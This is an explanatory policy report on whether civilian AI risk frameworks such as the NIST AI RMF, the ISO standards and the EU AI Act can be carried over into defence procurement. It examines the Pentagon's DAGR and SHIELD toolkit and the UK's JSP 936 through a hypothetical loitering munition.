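# Can civilian AI governance frameworks be carried over into defense procurement?

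## Civilian AI frameworks and how weapons are bought

Civilian AI governance frameworks are guides and standards for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI in business and civil government. Defence procurement is the process by which a state develops, tests and buys military equipment. Civilian frameworks have become relevant to defence procurement because ministries want AI in drones, missiles, targeting software and intelligence tools, and firms that sell mainly to businesses and consumers build most of the leading AI models. A ministry that buys from these firms can adopt a civilian framework, rewrite it for military use, or rely on its long-standing weapons rules. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have each tried a mix of these approaches.

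It is unclear whether civilian AI frameworks can be carried over into defense procurement, because they were mostly written for other products, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps doctors with diagnoses. Weapons harm people when they work as intended as well as when they fail. Much of the evidence about them is secret, and enemies will try to make them malfunction.

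### Where civil law stops

A defense ministry cannot simply rely on civil AI law, because the main civil rules exclude military use. The broadest of these is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists what the Act requires of the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit and policing. They must run a risk-management system, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the product is accurate, robust and secure. Amendments agreed in May 2026 postpone these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates.

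These rules do not apply to weapons, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of entity, including private contractors. It also covers systems that never enter the EU market, if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

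The Act's military exemption covers only systems that are exclusively military. The Act therefore applies if a firm sells one image-recognition system to both an army and a police force, or if someone uses a military system for police work. A defence buyer may benefit from documentation that a dual-use supplier already had to produce, but the Act gives no one a right to such documentation for a purely military product.

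The United States has no general AI statute of this kind. Its nearest equivalent for government purchases is a pair of memoranda from the White House budget office, OMB, which direct federal agencies to adopt AI quickly "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the audit office of the US Congress, dates both to 3 April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, and M-25-22, on its purchase, replaced two memoranda from the Biden administration.

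Both M-25-21 and M-25-22 exempt national security systems. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* says M-25-21 leaves such systems to other policies. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* says M-25-22 exempts AI that an agency acquires as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines that term broadly. It includes any information system whose function involves the command and control of military forces, or "involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system", but leaves out routine administration such as payroll and logistics. The memoranda therefore cover some of the Pentagon's AI, such as a model that answers soldiers' questions about their pay, but not a model that steers a missile.

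For weapons, then, ministries that want civilian methods must choose them. What they have mostly chosen from is a small set of voluntary documents.

### The NIST AI RMF

The best known of these frameworks is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civil agency in the US Commerce Department. Its origins are partly in defence. Congress ordered it in a law passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act for 2021, and NIST also traces it to recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI. NIST calls the framework "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so nothing in its scope excludes weapons. Its examples of uses for tailored versions are hiring and fair housing.

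NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. A rare but fatal failure can therefore outrank a frequent minor one, and NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, harm can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. Morgan Lewis' *NIST Releases New AI Risk Management Framework* summarises the harms to people as violations of individual liberties, threats to physical, psychological or economic safety, and discrimination against groups. NIST does not distinguish people the user must protect from those the user may lawfully attack, a distinction that a hospital or a bank does not need.

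NIST then names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be:

- valid and reliable, meaning that it does the job for which its makers intend it, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
- safe, meaning that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient, against attack and against unexpected change;
- accountable and transparent, so that people can find out what happened and who was responsible;
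- explainable and interpretable, so that they can find out how and why it produced an output;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since openness about a system that does not work does not make it trustworthy. The characteristics can also conflict. For instance, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and NIST leaves that tradeoff to human judgement in the setting where the system will be used.

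The framework's core consists of four functions, which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. *Govern* covers the whole organisation: leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff know who does what, and someone keeps an inventory of AI systems and a plan for retiring them. It also covers software and data from outside suppliers. *Map* sets out the context of a particular system: its purpose, the laws that apply, the people it may affect, and its knowledge limits. After completing *Map*, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

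*Measure* is the testing function. Teams document their test data and metrics, and show how the system performs in conditions like those it will be used in. They also record how far the results hold beyond the conditions it was developed in. NIST asks for assessors who did not build the system, and for a way for affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes. In *Manage*, the organisation uses the results to decide whether the system achieves its purpose. It then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each serious risk, and keeps the means to switch the system off. It also documents, for downstream buyers and users, the residual risk, which is the risk left once safeguards are working.

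Two features of the NIST framework matter a great deal to a defence buyer. Organisations may choose among its subcategories, which are not meant as a checklist, and NIST sets no level of acceptable risk. Users should follow their sector's risk limits where these exist and define reasonable ones where they don't. The framework comes closest to a hard stop when a system's risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible. Development and deployment should then cease until someone can manage the risks, but the user decides which risks are unacceptable.

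NIST's framework includes procurement as the task of whoever has authority to acquire AI from an outside developer. NIST acknowledges that the developer may measure risk differently from the buyer, may not disclose its methods, and often does not know how the buyer will use the product. NIST calls for documentation and supplier controls, which would partly address these problems, but the framework is voluntary, so the buyer needs a contract to compel the developer to provide them.

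In 2023, NIST could not say whether the framework makes AI any safer. It described evaluating the framework's effectiveness as future work and encouraged users to check for themselves.

NIST's home page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* describes version 1.0 as "being revised", and NIST had not released a successor by early December 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*. Those removals would probably eliminate the framework's category on workforce diversity, but they do not affect the four functions or the definition of risk, which are the parts a weapons buyer would use.

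The vocabulary around NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has changed more than its content. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), took the new title immediately but still lists the framework under its old name.

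NIST expects users to adapt the framework by writing "profiles", versions fitted to one sector or technology. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Outsiders also write profiles. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) fills in NIST's subcategories for developers of large AI models and makes some of them a minimum, including adversarial testing by "red teams" and fixed thresholds for unacceptable risk. A profile can therefore be much stricter than the framework. This one takes a civilian point of view and treats help with making weapons as a misuse that developers should prevent. The Pentagon's voluntary Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) adapts the same NIST text for military use.

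### The ISO standards and Japan's guidelines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two standards with different purposes that are often mentioned alongside the NIST framework.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adds AI-specific guidance to ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in any organisation. The user defines the scope and the criteria for judging risk, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks and monitors the results, keeping records and consulting throughout. Annexes list typical sources of AI risk and map the process to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. An engineer can apply the guidance to a single product. Nobody can be certified against it because it contains only advice.

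ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, does contain requirements, which apply to the organisation. A company must run an AI management system that includes a policy, named responsibilities, objectives, trained staff, internal audits and a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's main annex. The company must assess its risks, as well as the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. An accredited body can certify the company, typically for three years with a yearly check.

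That certificate is evidence that the supplier has an orderly way of managing AI. It does not show whether a given target-recognition model can tell a tank from a tractor, though a defence buyer could easily read it that way. Dhiman argues more generally that the tables matching ISO clauses to NIST functions and articles of EU law, now common among consultants, make the three look interchangeable. The ISO standard governs a company's management, the NIST framework a process for handling risk, and the EU law a product on the market.

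Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, first issued by the economy and communications ministries in April 2024, divide responsibilities by role. They merged three older sets of guidance and carry no penalties. Ten principles apply to all businesses, including human-centredness, safety, fairness, security, transparency and accountability, and each role has its own recommendations. Developers, who build and train models, should make sure training data is lawful and of good quality, check for bias, test for safety and keep records that allow later verification. Providers, who put a model into a product or service, should build in safeguards, watch for new vulnerabilities and tell customers what the system can and cannot do. Business users should stay within the provider's intended use, check outputs before relying on them and report problems to the provider. The guidelines do not cover people who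 use AI outside business.

That division suits procurement fairly well, because military AI has a similar chain, in which a software firm trains the model, a defence contractor fits it into a weapon, and armed forces use it. It fits the armed forces less well, because soldiers in combat may have to use the equipment in conditions it wasn't designed for, whereas a business user that dislikes its provider's limits can buy another product.

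The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) is newer than the business guidelines and ranks above them. It is a Japanese cabinet-level decision, made in December 2025 under the country's own AI Act, and it calls for other domestic guidelines to be revised to fit it. Like them, it is voluntary. It sets no single standard of what is appropriate, but recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as one way to organise AI governance. Unlike the EU Act, it has no military exemption, though guidance without penalties has less need of one. It addresses the national government as a whole and asks every ministry to appoint an officer for AI governance.

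### From concept to fielding

Weapons buyers were already managing risk before AI, and the easiest way to see how is to follow one weapon through procurement. The example here is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries an image-recognition model, trained by a civilian software firm, that picks out armoured vehicles. The stages below follow the traditional American sequence for large programmes. British practice uses different names but much the same order, and urgent purchases everywhere compress or skip some stages.

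**Concept.** An armed service states what it needs, such as a way to stop armoured columns beyond the range of its guns. Analysts compare the munition with alternatives like artillery or crewed aircraft. Two controls start at this stage, before anything has been built.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to review new weapons and determine whether their use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from a weapon's study and development through to its acquisition and adoption, so the review should start before the weapon is finished. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. These questions come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires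 attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. Britain and Japan are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results.

System safety is the other control. American programmes follow MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard under which engineers list a design's hazards, grade each by severity and probability, reduce them and verify the reduction. An official must then accept the remaining risk, with more serious risks going to more senior officials. For the munition, an early list might include a warhead that detonates in the launcher or a drone that turns back towards its operator. The standard is meant to prevent mishaps, which it defines chiefly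 by *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so it does not cover the destruction of the intended target.

During the prototype stage, competing firms build early versions, and the ministry finds out which technology is ready. The ministry also writes the contract for full development at this stage, when it has the most leverage over the software firm. If the contract doesn't give the ministry access to training data, test results or the model itself, later testers will have to treat the model as a black box. A civilian framework is most useful at this stage because a contract written for airframes and explosives could easily omit NIST's questions about data, intended use and suppliers.

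During **developmental testing**, engineers check the munition against its specification under controlled conditions, first in parts and then as a whole. For example, they test whether the model recognises the vehicle types in the contract, at the stated range, in haze. Finding failures at this stage is useful because they are still fairly cheap to fix. Safety work happens at the same time, and under MIL-STD-882 an official must accept the known risks before the trials expose anybody to them. Software is assessed separately, with more rigorous analysis and testing the more control it has over a dangerous function and the worse the possible mishap.

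British contractors must also meet Defence Standard 00-056, which requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Defence Standard 00-055 adds requirements for software and other programmable parts, and such standards can set numerical limits on failure. Learned models fit these methods badly. Engineers can inspect ordinary code line by line and trace each part to a requirement, but an image-recognition model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

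In the **operational test**, troops like those who will use the munition take over from engineers and try it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, with camouflage, jamming and an opposing force. A weapon that meets its full specification can still fail here because its operators are tired or the vehicles do not look like those in the images it was trained on. US law bars a major programme from going beyond a low initial rate of production until it has completed this testing, and a Pentagon test office outside the programme's chain of command reports on the results. None of the civilian frameworks has a comparable requirement. NIST recommends independent assessors and a decision on whether to proceed, but both are voluntary.

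At the fielding stage, the ministry orders in quantity, trains units and deploys the munition. For a conventional shell, the risk work would now be mostly finished. For this weapon, the software firm will want to retrain the model, perhaps within weeks, as the enemy changes or repaints its vehicles. Each retraining can alter what the weapon recognises, but the safety evidence and legal review cover only the earlier version. A significant modification calls for a new weapons review, though Article 36 contains no test of when a software update is significant. NIST asks for monitoring in use and a plan for managing changes, and it warns that AI systems may learn from data that shifts over time in ways that are hard to understand. On this point, the civilian framework describes the product more accurately than rules developed for shells and airframes.

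## Adapting a civilian framework: the US risk guide

DAGR, the Pentagon's adaptation of the NIST framework, is part of the Responsible AI Toolkit, a larger collection of questions and software that is also voluntary. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy across the US Department of Defense (DoD), released the toolkit in November 2023.

### The argument that trust speeds adoption

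CDAO argues that a well-tailored risk framework speeds projects up, despite the reputation such frameworks have for slowing them down. It reasons that doubt about AI causes more delay than paperwork does.

Some of that doubt comes from the officials who approve systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) attributes the slow uptake of military AI to uncertainty about how to develop, test and buy it. Five of its seven authors work at CDAO. Without an agreed list of what evidence is sufficient, an official can always ask for another test of a target-recognition model. Safety, cybersecurity and ethics offices also run separate reviews, so developers repeat tests or write slightly different reports for each. With a shared framework, suppliers would know the questions in advance and several offices could use the same answers.

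The soldiers who receive the system then have to decide whether to rely on it. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* rejects the "common objection" that responsible AI gets in the way of fighting, and argues that it "enables warfighter trust in AI capabilities". In *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, Johnson and Hanna (2024), two Pentagon officials, add that operators can concentrate better on the mission if they know that developers have already worked to reduce failures. They also count slowness as a risk, since a rival may innovate faster. When CDAO published a version of the toolkit for generative AI in December 2024, its head, Radha Plumb, said that faster adoption "requires that our leaders and warfighters trust AI-enabled tools".

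Starting from a civilian text helps because a commercial supplier may already know its vocabulary, and allies can adopt it too. By February 2024 CDAO had developed a version of the toolkit for NATO and was starting to work with South Korea on it, according to Johnson and Hanna.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Johnson and Hanna said the toolkit would make it possible to track how responsible AI affects mission success, but they presented no results. GAO reports that DoD counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, which shows that adoption is happening but not whether the toolkit sped it up. Trust also helps only when it is warranted. A crew that trusts a model with a hidden weakness is worse off than a crew that double-checks it. CDAO's own phrase is "justified confidence", so the toolkit has to be judged by how well it helps crews tell whether a system can be trusted.

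### The toolkit and the SHIELD assessment

The toolkit consists of a long series of questions about a project and a list of more than 70 tools that help answer them. CDAO drew on the NIST framework, earlier guidelines from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during design. Most of the tools are open-source products from industry. CDAO does not endorse them, and staff still need the usual approval before installing one.

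The questions form an assessment called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps. Here is how a team might apply it to the loitering munition from the previous section:

- **Set Foundations.** The team lists the laws and policies that apply and the harms and opportunities it can foresee. It condenses them into "Statements of Concern", such as "the model may mistake tractors for armoured vehicles in dust".
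- **Hone Operationalizations.** The team turns each concern into something it can measure, here the error rate on images of dusty farm vehicles.
- **Improve and Innovate.** It tries to bring the error rate down, perhaps with more training images, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
- **Evaluate Status.** It measures the new model against the benchmark.
- **Log for Traceability.** It checks the records, shares lessons and notes where no good test or remedy exists yet.
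- **Detect via Continuous Monitoring.** After fielding, it watches for falling performance.

The Statements of Concern are probably the most useful part. They stay in use throughout the project, so testers can still see concerns raised at the design stage.

DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives an example of how a general principle becomes a technical requirement. One of DoD's ethical principles is that a system should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". For a project that detects and tracks objects, the toolkit points to methods for estimating the model's certainty and flagging inputs unlike its training data. A munition with such a method could hold fire on a vehicle unlike any in its training data, or refer the decision to its operator.

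Some questions are labelled "gate", meaning that the team should deal with them before the next stage of development. A short edition contains mostly these questions. Each question also lists the roles that should answer, approve or be consulted, so a programme manager does not have to consult every expert. DoD leaves many of the thresholds for passing a gate to project staff, on the grounds that they know the subject best, but they also have a deadline to meet, which gives them a reason to set the thresholds low.

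The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. But Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the department's AI ethical principles, and a completed SHIELD assessment is one way to do so. Johnson and Hanna described the directive as a trial for similar requirements in other policies, which would give the toolkit considerable practical force.

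### What DAGR takes from NIST

DAGR supplies the risk assessment that starts a SHIELD assessment. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* sets NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI beside five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and tells users to consider both. The two lists match up roughly like this:

| NIST characteristic | Closest Pentagon principle | What the principle requires |
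|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing for safety, security and effectiveness within them |
| Accountable and transparent | Responsible; traceable | Staff who use judgement and stay responsible; methods that others can audit |
| Explainable and interpretable | Traceable | Staff who understand the technology and how it was developed |
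| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Privacy-enhanced | None | |
| None | Governable | The ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |

Most items on NIST's civilian list have a military counterpart, but privacy does not. NIST's list also has no entry for an off switch, although its framework covers shutdown elsewhere. NIST refers to *harmful* bias, while the Pentagon refers to *unintended* bias, which excludes deliberate bias such as that of a model built to pick out one army's vehicles.

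In DAGR, DoD kept NIST's definition of risk, the four possible responses to risk and the concept of residual risk, but it did not organise the guide around NIST's four functions. It also added two devices of its own.

STOPES is a list of six factors under which users sort their risks. It extends PEST, a business checklist of political, economic, social and technological conditions.

- *Social* factors include income, education, race, employment and public perceptions.
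- *Technological* factors concern what happens to the organisation if the system breaks down, works incorrectly or is compromised.
- *Operational* factors include losses in combat, failures of internal processes, reputation, law, ethics, and the way people and machines interact.
- *Political* factors include legislation, government policy and international relations.
- *Economic* factors include funding, labour and the process of buying.
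- *Sustainability* factors include the environment, energy use and "human security".

The list reflects its civilian origins. It puts combat, the law and ethics under the same heading as office procedure and reputation, and it has no heading for the enemy, though a compromised system would count as a technological risk. If the munition attacked a tractor, the accident would fall under four factors: operational because it is a legal problem, political because it is a diplomatic one, social because it hurts public opinion, and sustainability because it affects human security. DAGR's method puts each risk under one factor, so two careful assessors could file the same accident under different ones.

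DISARM is a hierarchy that sets the order in which users should tackle problems. Its levels, from the bottom up, are data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data comes first because errors there spread upwards. If the training images show only clean, undamaged tanks, a secure network and a well-trained crew will not help the munition recognise a muddy one. Users should keep returning to the lower levels, since new data can undo earlier work. This is sensible engineering advice that would apply equally well to a hospital or a bank.

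DAGR also describes how risks can shift over a system's life, run in both directions between a system and its surroundings, and pass from one AI system to another. An enemy who repaints vehicles in response to the munition, for example, changes the surroundings on which the munition's test results depend.

### How the scoring works

Users first define extreme, major, modest and minor consequences. They then place each risk in one of four probability bands: very unlikely (about 0 to 20%), unlikely (21 to 50%), likely (51 to 80%) or very likely (81 to 100%). A four-by-four matrix gives a score for each combination of consequence and probability. After choosing a safeguard, users score the risk again to get the residual risk.

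DoD works through an example in which a safeguard cuts the probability from "likely" to "very unlikely" but the consequence stays extreme, so the score falls from 12 to 4. Both scores fit a matrix that multiplies ranks from 1 to 4, where an extreme consequence ranks 4, "likely" ranks 3 and "very unlikely" ranks 1.

Next, users add up the scores under each STOPES factor. Three technological risks that score 1, 3 and 3 give a factor sum of 7.

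A system's residual factor sums can then be added to those of systems that depend on it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone's AI tells the munition where to search. The assessors estimate how strongly the munition depends on the drone as a percentage, multiply each of the drone's residual factor sums by it, and add the results to the munition's own sums. In DAGR's example, a social factor sum of 7 and a dependency of 30% add 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 to the receiving system's social sum. The receiving system's economic sum rises from 4 to 4.3 because the other system adds 0.3.

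When two systems influence each other, users repeat the calculation in both directions, and the percentages may differ. For example, the first system might have a factor sum of 7 and the second a sum of 4. If the first influences the second by 30% and the second influences the first by 70%, the totals are 9.8 for the first (7 + 0.7 × 4) and 6.1 for the second (4 + 0.3 × 7).

DAGR usefully makes people think about dependencies, which a review of one product at a time can easily miss. The percentage is harder to defend because DAGR contains no method for estimating it, and "30% influence" could mean that the munition uses the drone's data on 30% of flights or that the data supplies 30% of the input to each decision. The calculation also adds up each factor separately, so a technological fault in the drone adds only to the munition's technological sum, even though a faulty map might lead to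 an unlawful attack, which belongs under another factor.

Finally, DAGR lets the decision maker set how much risk is acceptable. Under its sample limit, every risk scores below 6, the sum of each factor is below 30, and there is zero risk of human or environmental harm. A weapon can hardly meet that last condition as written.

On the numbers alone, the sample limit is quite permissive. The extreme risk above has a residual score of 4, which passes the limit of "below 6". But "very unlikely" covers probabilities up to about 20%, so an extreme consequence with that probability can pass. The safety standard MIL-STD-882 includes sample bands that label a mishap "frequent" once its probability over an item's life reaches 10%. A 15% risk could therefore be rated "frequent" under MIL-STD-882 and "very unlikely" under DAGR.

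The bands are also so wide that a safeguard can cut the chance of disaster from 20% to one in a million without changing the score of 4. A team that cares only about its score therefore has no reason to pay for the safeguard.

### Can ranks be added?

A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that DAGR's scores are ranks. They put risks in order, but the gaps between them have no fixed size, so adding them produces a number with no clear meaning. For example, two risks that score 3 together outweigh one that scores 4. If the 4 were relabeled as a 10, the order would stay the same, but the single risk would outweigh the pair even though nothing about the weapon had changed.

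Under the sample limit, a project can pass even though it will probably suffer an extreme consequence, while a project with only trivial risks can fail. For example, a project might have seven separate risks under one factor, each with an extreme consequence that harms no people or nature, such as the enemy capturing and copying the model by a different route. Each scores 4, so the sum is 28 and the project passes. If each risk has a 20% probability and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. A project with thirty trivial risks, each scoring 1, reaches 30 and fails.

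Sums also depend on how people divide problems into entries. A conscientious team that splits one problem into three entries will usually get a higher total than a careless team that lists it once. Overlapping factors make this worse, since DAGR's sustainability heading includes social and economic matters that have their own headings. If anyone used the sums to compare suppliers, the one with the shortest list of risks would have an advantage.

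DAGR can be defended as a tool meant to start discussions. DoD describes the scoring as qualitative, and says that DAGR's questions are not "go/no-go criteria" and do not grant authority to operate a system. If a project misses its threshold, the decision to field it should go to a more senior level, but the project isn't cancelled. On this view, whether a sum is 27 or 31 matters less than the discussion needed to reach it, in which a commander, an engineer and a lawyer have to agree on what "extreme" means and notice the risk that they had all assumed was someone else's responsibility.

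That defends the questions well, but the sums only partly. A threshold for escalation still filters projects, so one with a sum of 31 gets a senior official's attention, while one with a sum of 28 and a 79% chance of disaster may not. MIL-STD-882 also uses ranks, but officials accept each risk individually, so a low total can't hide a serious risk. DAGR would lose little if its users did the same. They could keep the matrix as an aid to discussion, report the worst risks one by one, with real probabilities where they have them, and leave out the sums.

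### Where civilian rules already bind weapons

Two documents from 2025 connect civilian material to defence processes in other ways, and neither of them uses DAGR's sums.

DoD (2025) issued version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* on 14 July. The Pentagon already had a Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the NIST AI RMF despite the similar name. The Pentagon's framework is a cybersecurity process that follows another NIST publication, SP 800-37. Officials judge how sensitive a system is, choose security controls, check that they work and decide whether to authorise the system. No DoD system, including weapons, may operate without that authorisation.

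The Pentagon has already made one civilian NIST process compulsory for weapons, which is perhaps the best evidence that civilian frameworks can be carried over into defense. The transfer was easier because security specialists in banks and power companies also plan for hostile attackers, and because the Pentagon wrote the requirement into its own instructions. The controls come from a catalogue for national security systems, which the Pentagon also applies to all its other systems.

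The 2025 guide fits AI into this process by separating the model from the computers that run it. The computers, or "infrastructure layer", need an authorisation to operate, but the model does not need its own. Specialists assess the model and add their evidence to the authorisation file. This evidence includes where the model came from, how its makers trained it, what is in its software, and the results of scans and tests. The guide's tables match known attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data, to specific controls. When a weakness can't be fixed before deployment, the authorising official must either refuse the system or justify the decision in writing and track the problem.

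This matters for the munition whose supplier wants to retrain its model every few weeks. Adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but the team must still check that it doesn't create an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. If the risk has changed, the system should need a new decision, and the authorising official has the final word. This process is workable for security, but it doesn't establish whether the retrained model still recognises the right vehicles.

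Under the guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though they should take it into account. For performance expectations, DoD refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit and to the plans of individual military organisations. A compulsory process therefore relies on a voluntary one to address how well the model performs, which is what a commander most wants to know. A programme that skips the toolkit can still get its cybersecurity authorisation, although other binding rules do cover testing.

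Kapusta and colleagues try to combine performance, safety, security and law in one argument, an assurance case, which extends the British safety case to the system's whole purpose. The system's stakeholders decide whether to accept the case. Its main claim is always that the system will achieve its purpose, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. Smaller claims support this one. For the munition, one might be that the model recognises listed vehicles in daylight at a stated range, and another that paint and netting cause errors no more often than a stated rate.

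The work has three phases. Developers first describe the system and its setting, define the claims, and agree on what evidence would support them and who will judge it. They then test, fix and retest the system until the reviewers accept the main claim. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. Acceptance lasts only while the system stays within its scope and its evidence stays current, which suits a model that changes often.

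The framework takes its definition of an AI system from NIST and its definition of risk from MIL-STD-882. It also draws on ISO 31000, on IEC 31010 for choosing assessment techniques, and on ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices. It encourages developers to reuse evidence from existing safety, security and legal reviews so that the assurance case replaces some paperwork.

Kapusta and colleagues give a good example of why one argument is better than separate reviews. A cybersecurity team looks for ordinary software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an enemy could make the robot swerve by putting a printed pattern in front of its camera, so the robot is still dangerous even though each review is sound. DAGR could also miss this danger if its users put security and safety under separate factors and scored each as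 low.

Because it is so flexible, the framework settles very little by itself. It sets no acceptable level of risk, prescribes no particular test and assigns no responsibilities. The paper acknowledges that programmes would need more detail before they could use the framework, and suggests templates and a database of common AI hazards as next steps. The framework is only a research proposal, and no programme has to follow it. Still, it handles the munition better than DAGR does, because a reviewer can challenge a specific claim about recognising vehicles in dust much more easily than a score of 28.

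### The framework due in fiscal 2024

CDAO intended DAGR to be a first step. The toolkit's executive summary said the office would work with NIST to develop DAGR into a Pentagon-specific AI risk management framework in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. According to DoD's description of the toolkit, a first working version was due in the third quarter of 2024.

That framework does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026 the public list in CDAO's *Resources* included the original toolkit and its generative AI edition, but no Pentagon AI framework. The July 2025 cybersecurity guide, where one would expect to find such a framework cited, refers to NIST's framework and the toolkit instead. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a September 2025 talk, Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, described links from the toolkit to MIL-STD-882 and the NIST AI RMF, but mentioned neither DAGR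 nor a Pentagon successor. An unpublished draft may exist, but suppliers could not follow it.

CDAO had also been working on department-wide guidance that would have been harder to ignore. It said in its *Statement on DoD 2024* that it was developing rules for carrying out the minimum risk practices in a White House memorandum, M-24-10, and in a national security memorandum on AI, and for certifying compliance with them. The White House has since replaced M-24-10, removing part of the basis for that work.

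DAGR therefore remains what it was in 2023, a recommended practice that supersedes no existing rule. The toolkit around it is still in use, and CDAO's *Responsible AI* page was offering it in September 2026. GAO found that CDAO's Responsible AI Division also keeps its original task of speeding up adoption by building trust, even though a January 2026 strategy now puts speed first. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

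## Adding civil standards to defence rules: the UK directive

The UK Ministry of Defence kept its own rules on safety, quality and risk, whereas the Pentagon's CDAO rewrote a civilian framework for defence. The ministry's 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, requires staff to use civil standards where they fit and adds requirements only to cover what changes with AI and military use. JSPs are a series of internal rules.

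Part 1 of JSP 936 applies to all ministry staff throughout a system's life, from early research to disposal. Unlike DAGR, it contains compulsory requirements, marked "must", as well as recommended practices, marked "should". It covers image recognition for surveillance, battle-planning tools and language models used in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office assistants. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

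### The case for starting with defence rules

An AI model always works inside a larger system, such as a vehicle, a missile or a headquarters, and somebody is already responsible for that system's safety. The safety case for the loitering munition must cover both a warhead that detonates early and a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank. If AI had a separate framework, one team would examine the model and another would examine the rest of the weapon. Under JSP 936, a team that finds a hazard in the model must pass it to the safety process for the whole system.

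The older rules also provide a baseline for risk. NIST leaves users to set their own limits, whereas the ministry can often start from the risk it already tolerates. If AI plans vehicle routes that staff used to plan by hand, the directive allows the team to argue that the risk of failure is no greater than before, which is much easier to assess than how safe a route planner ought to be.

Civil standards then supply what the defence rules lack, so the ministry doesn't have to write it. For example, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) issued a notice on machine learning in military aircraft, which referred developers to guidance from the European and British civil aviation regulators and from a club of safety engineers. The MAA recommended that early applications use models that stay fixed once trained, within a defined operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which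 a system is designed and shown to work. The civil regulators provide the method, but the MAA still decides whether the aircraft may fly.

The main objection is that the older rules fit learned models poorly. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that developers using machine learning often cannot trace a requirement down to the software. Instead, they must show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. The ministry forbids the use of AI where the remaining doubt is too great. Defence Standard 00-055 covers machine learning but no other kind of AI.

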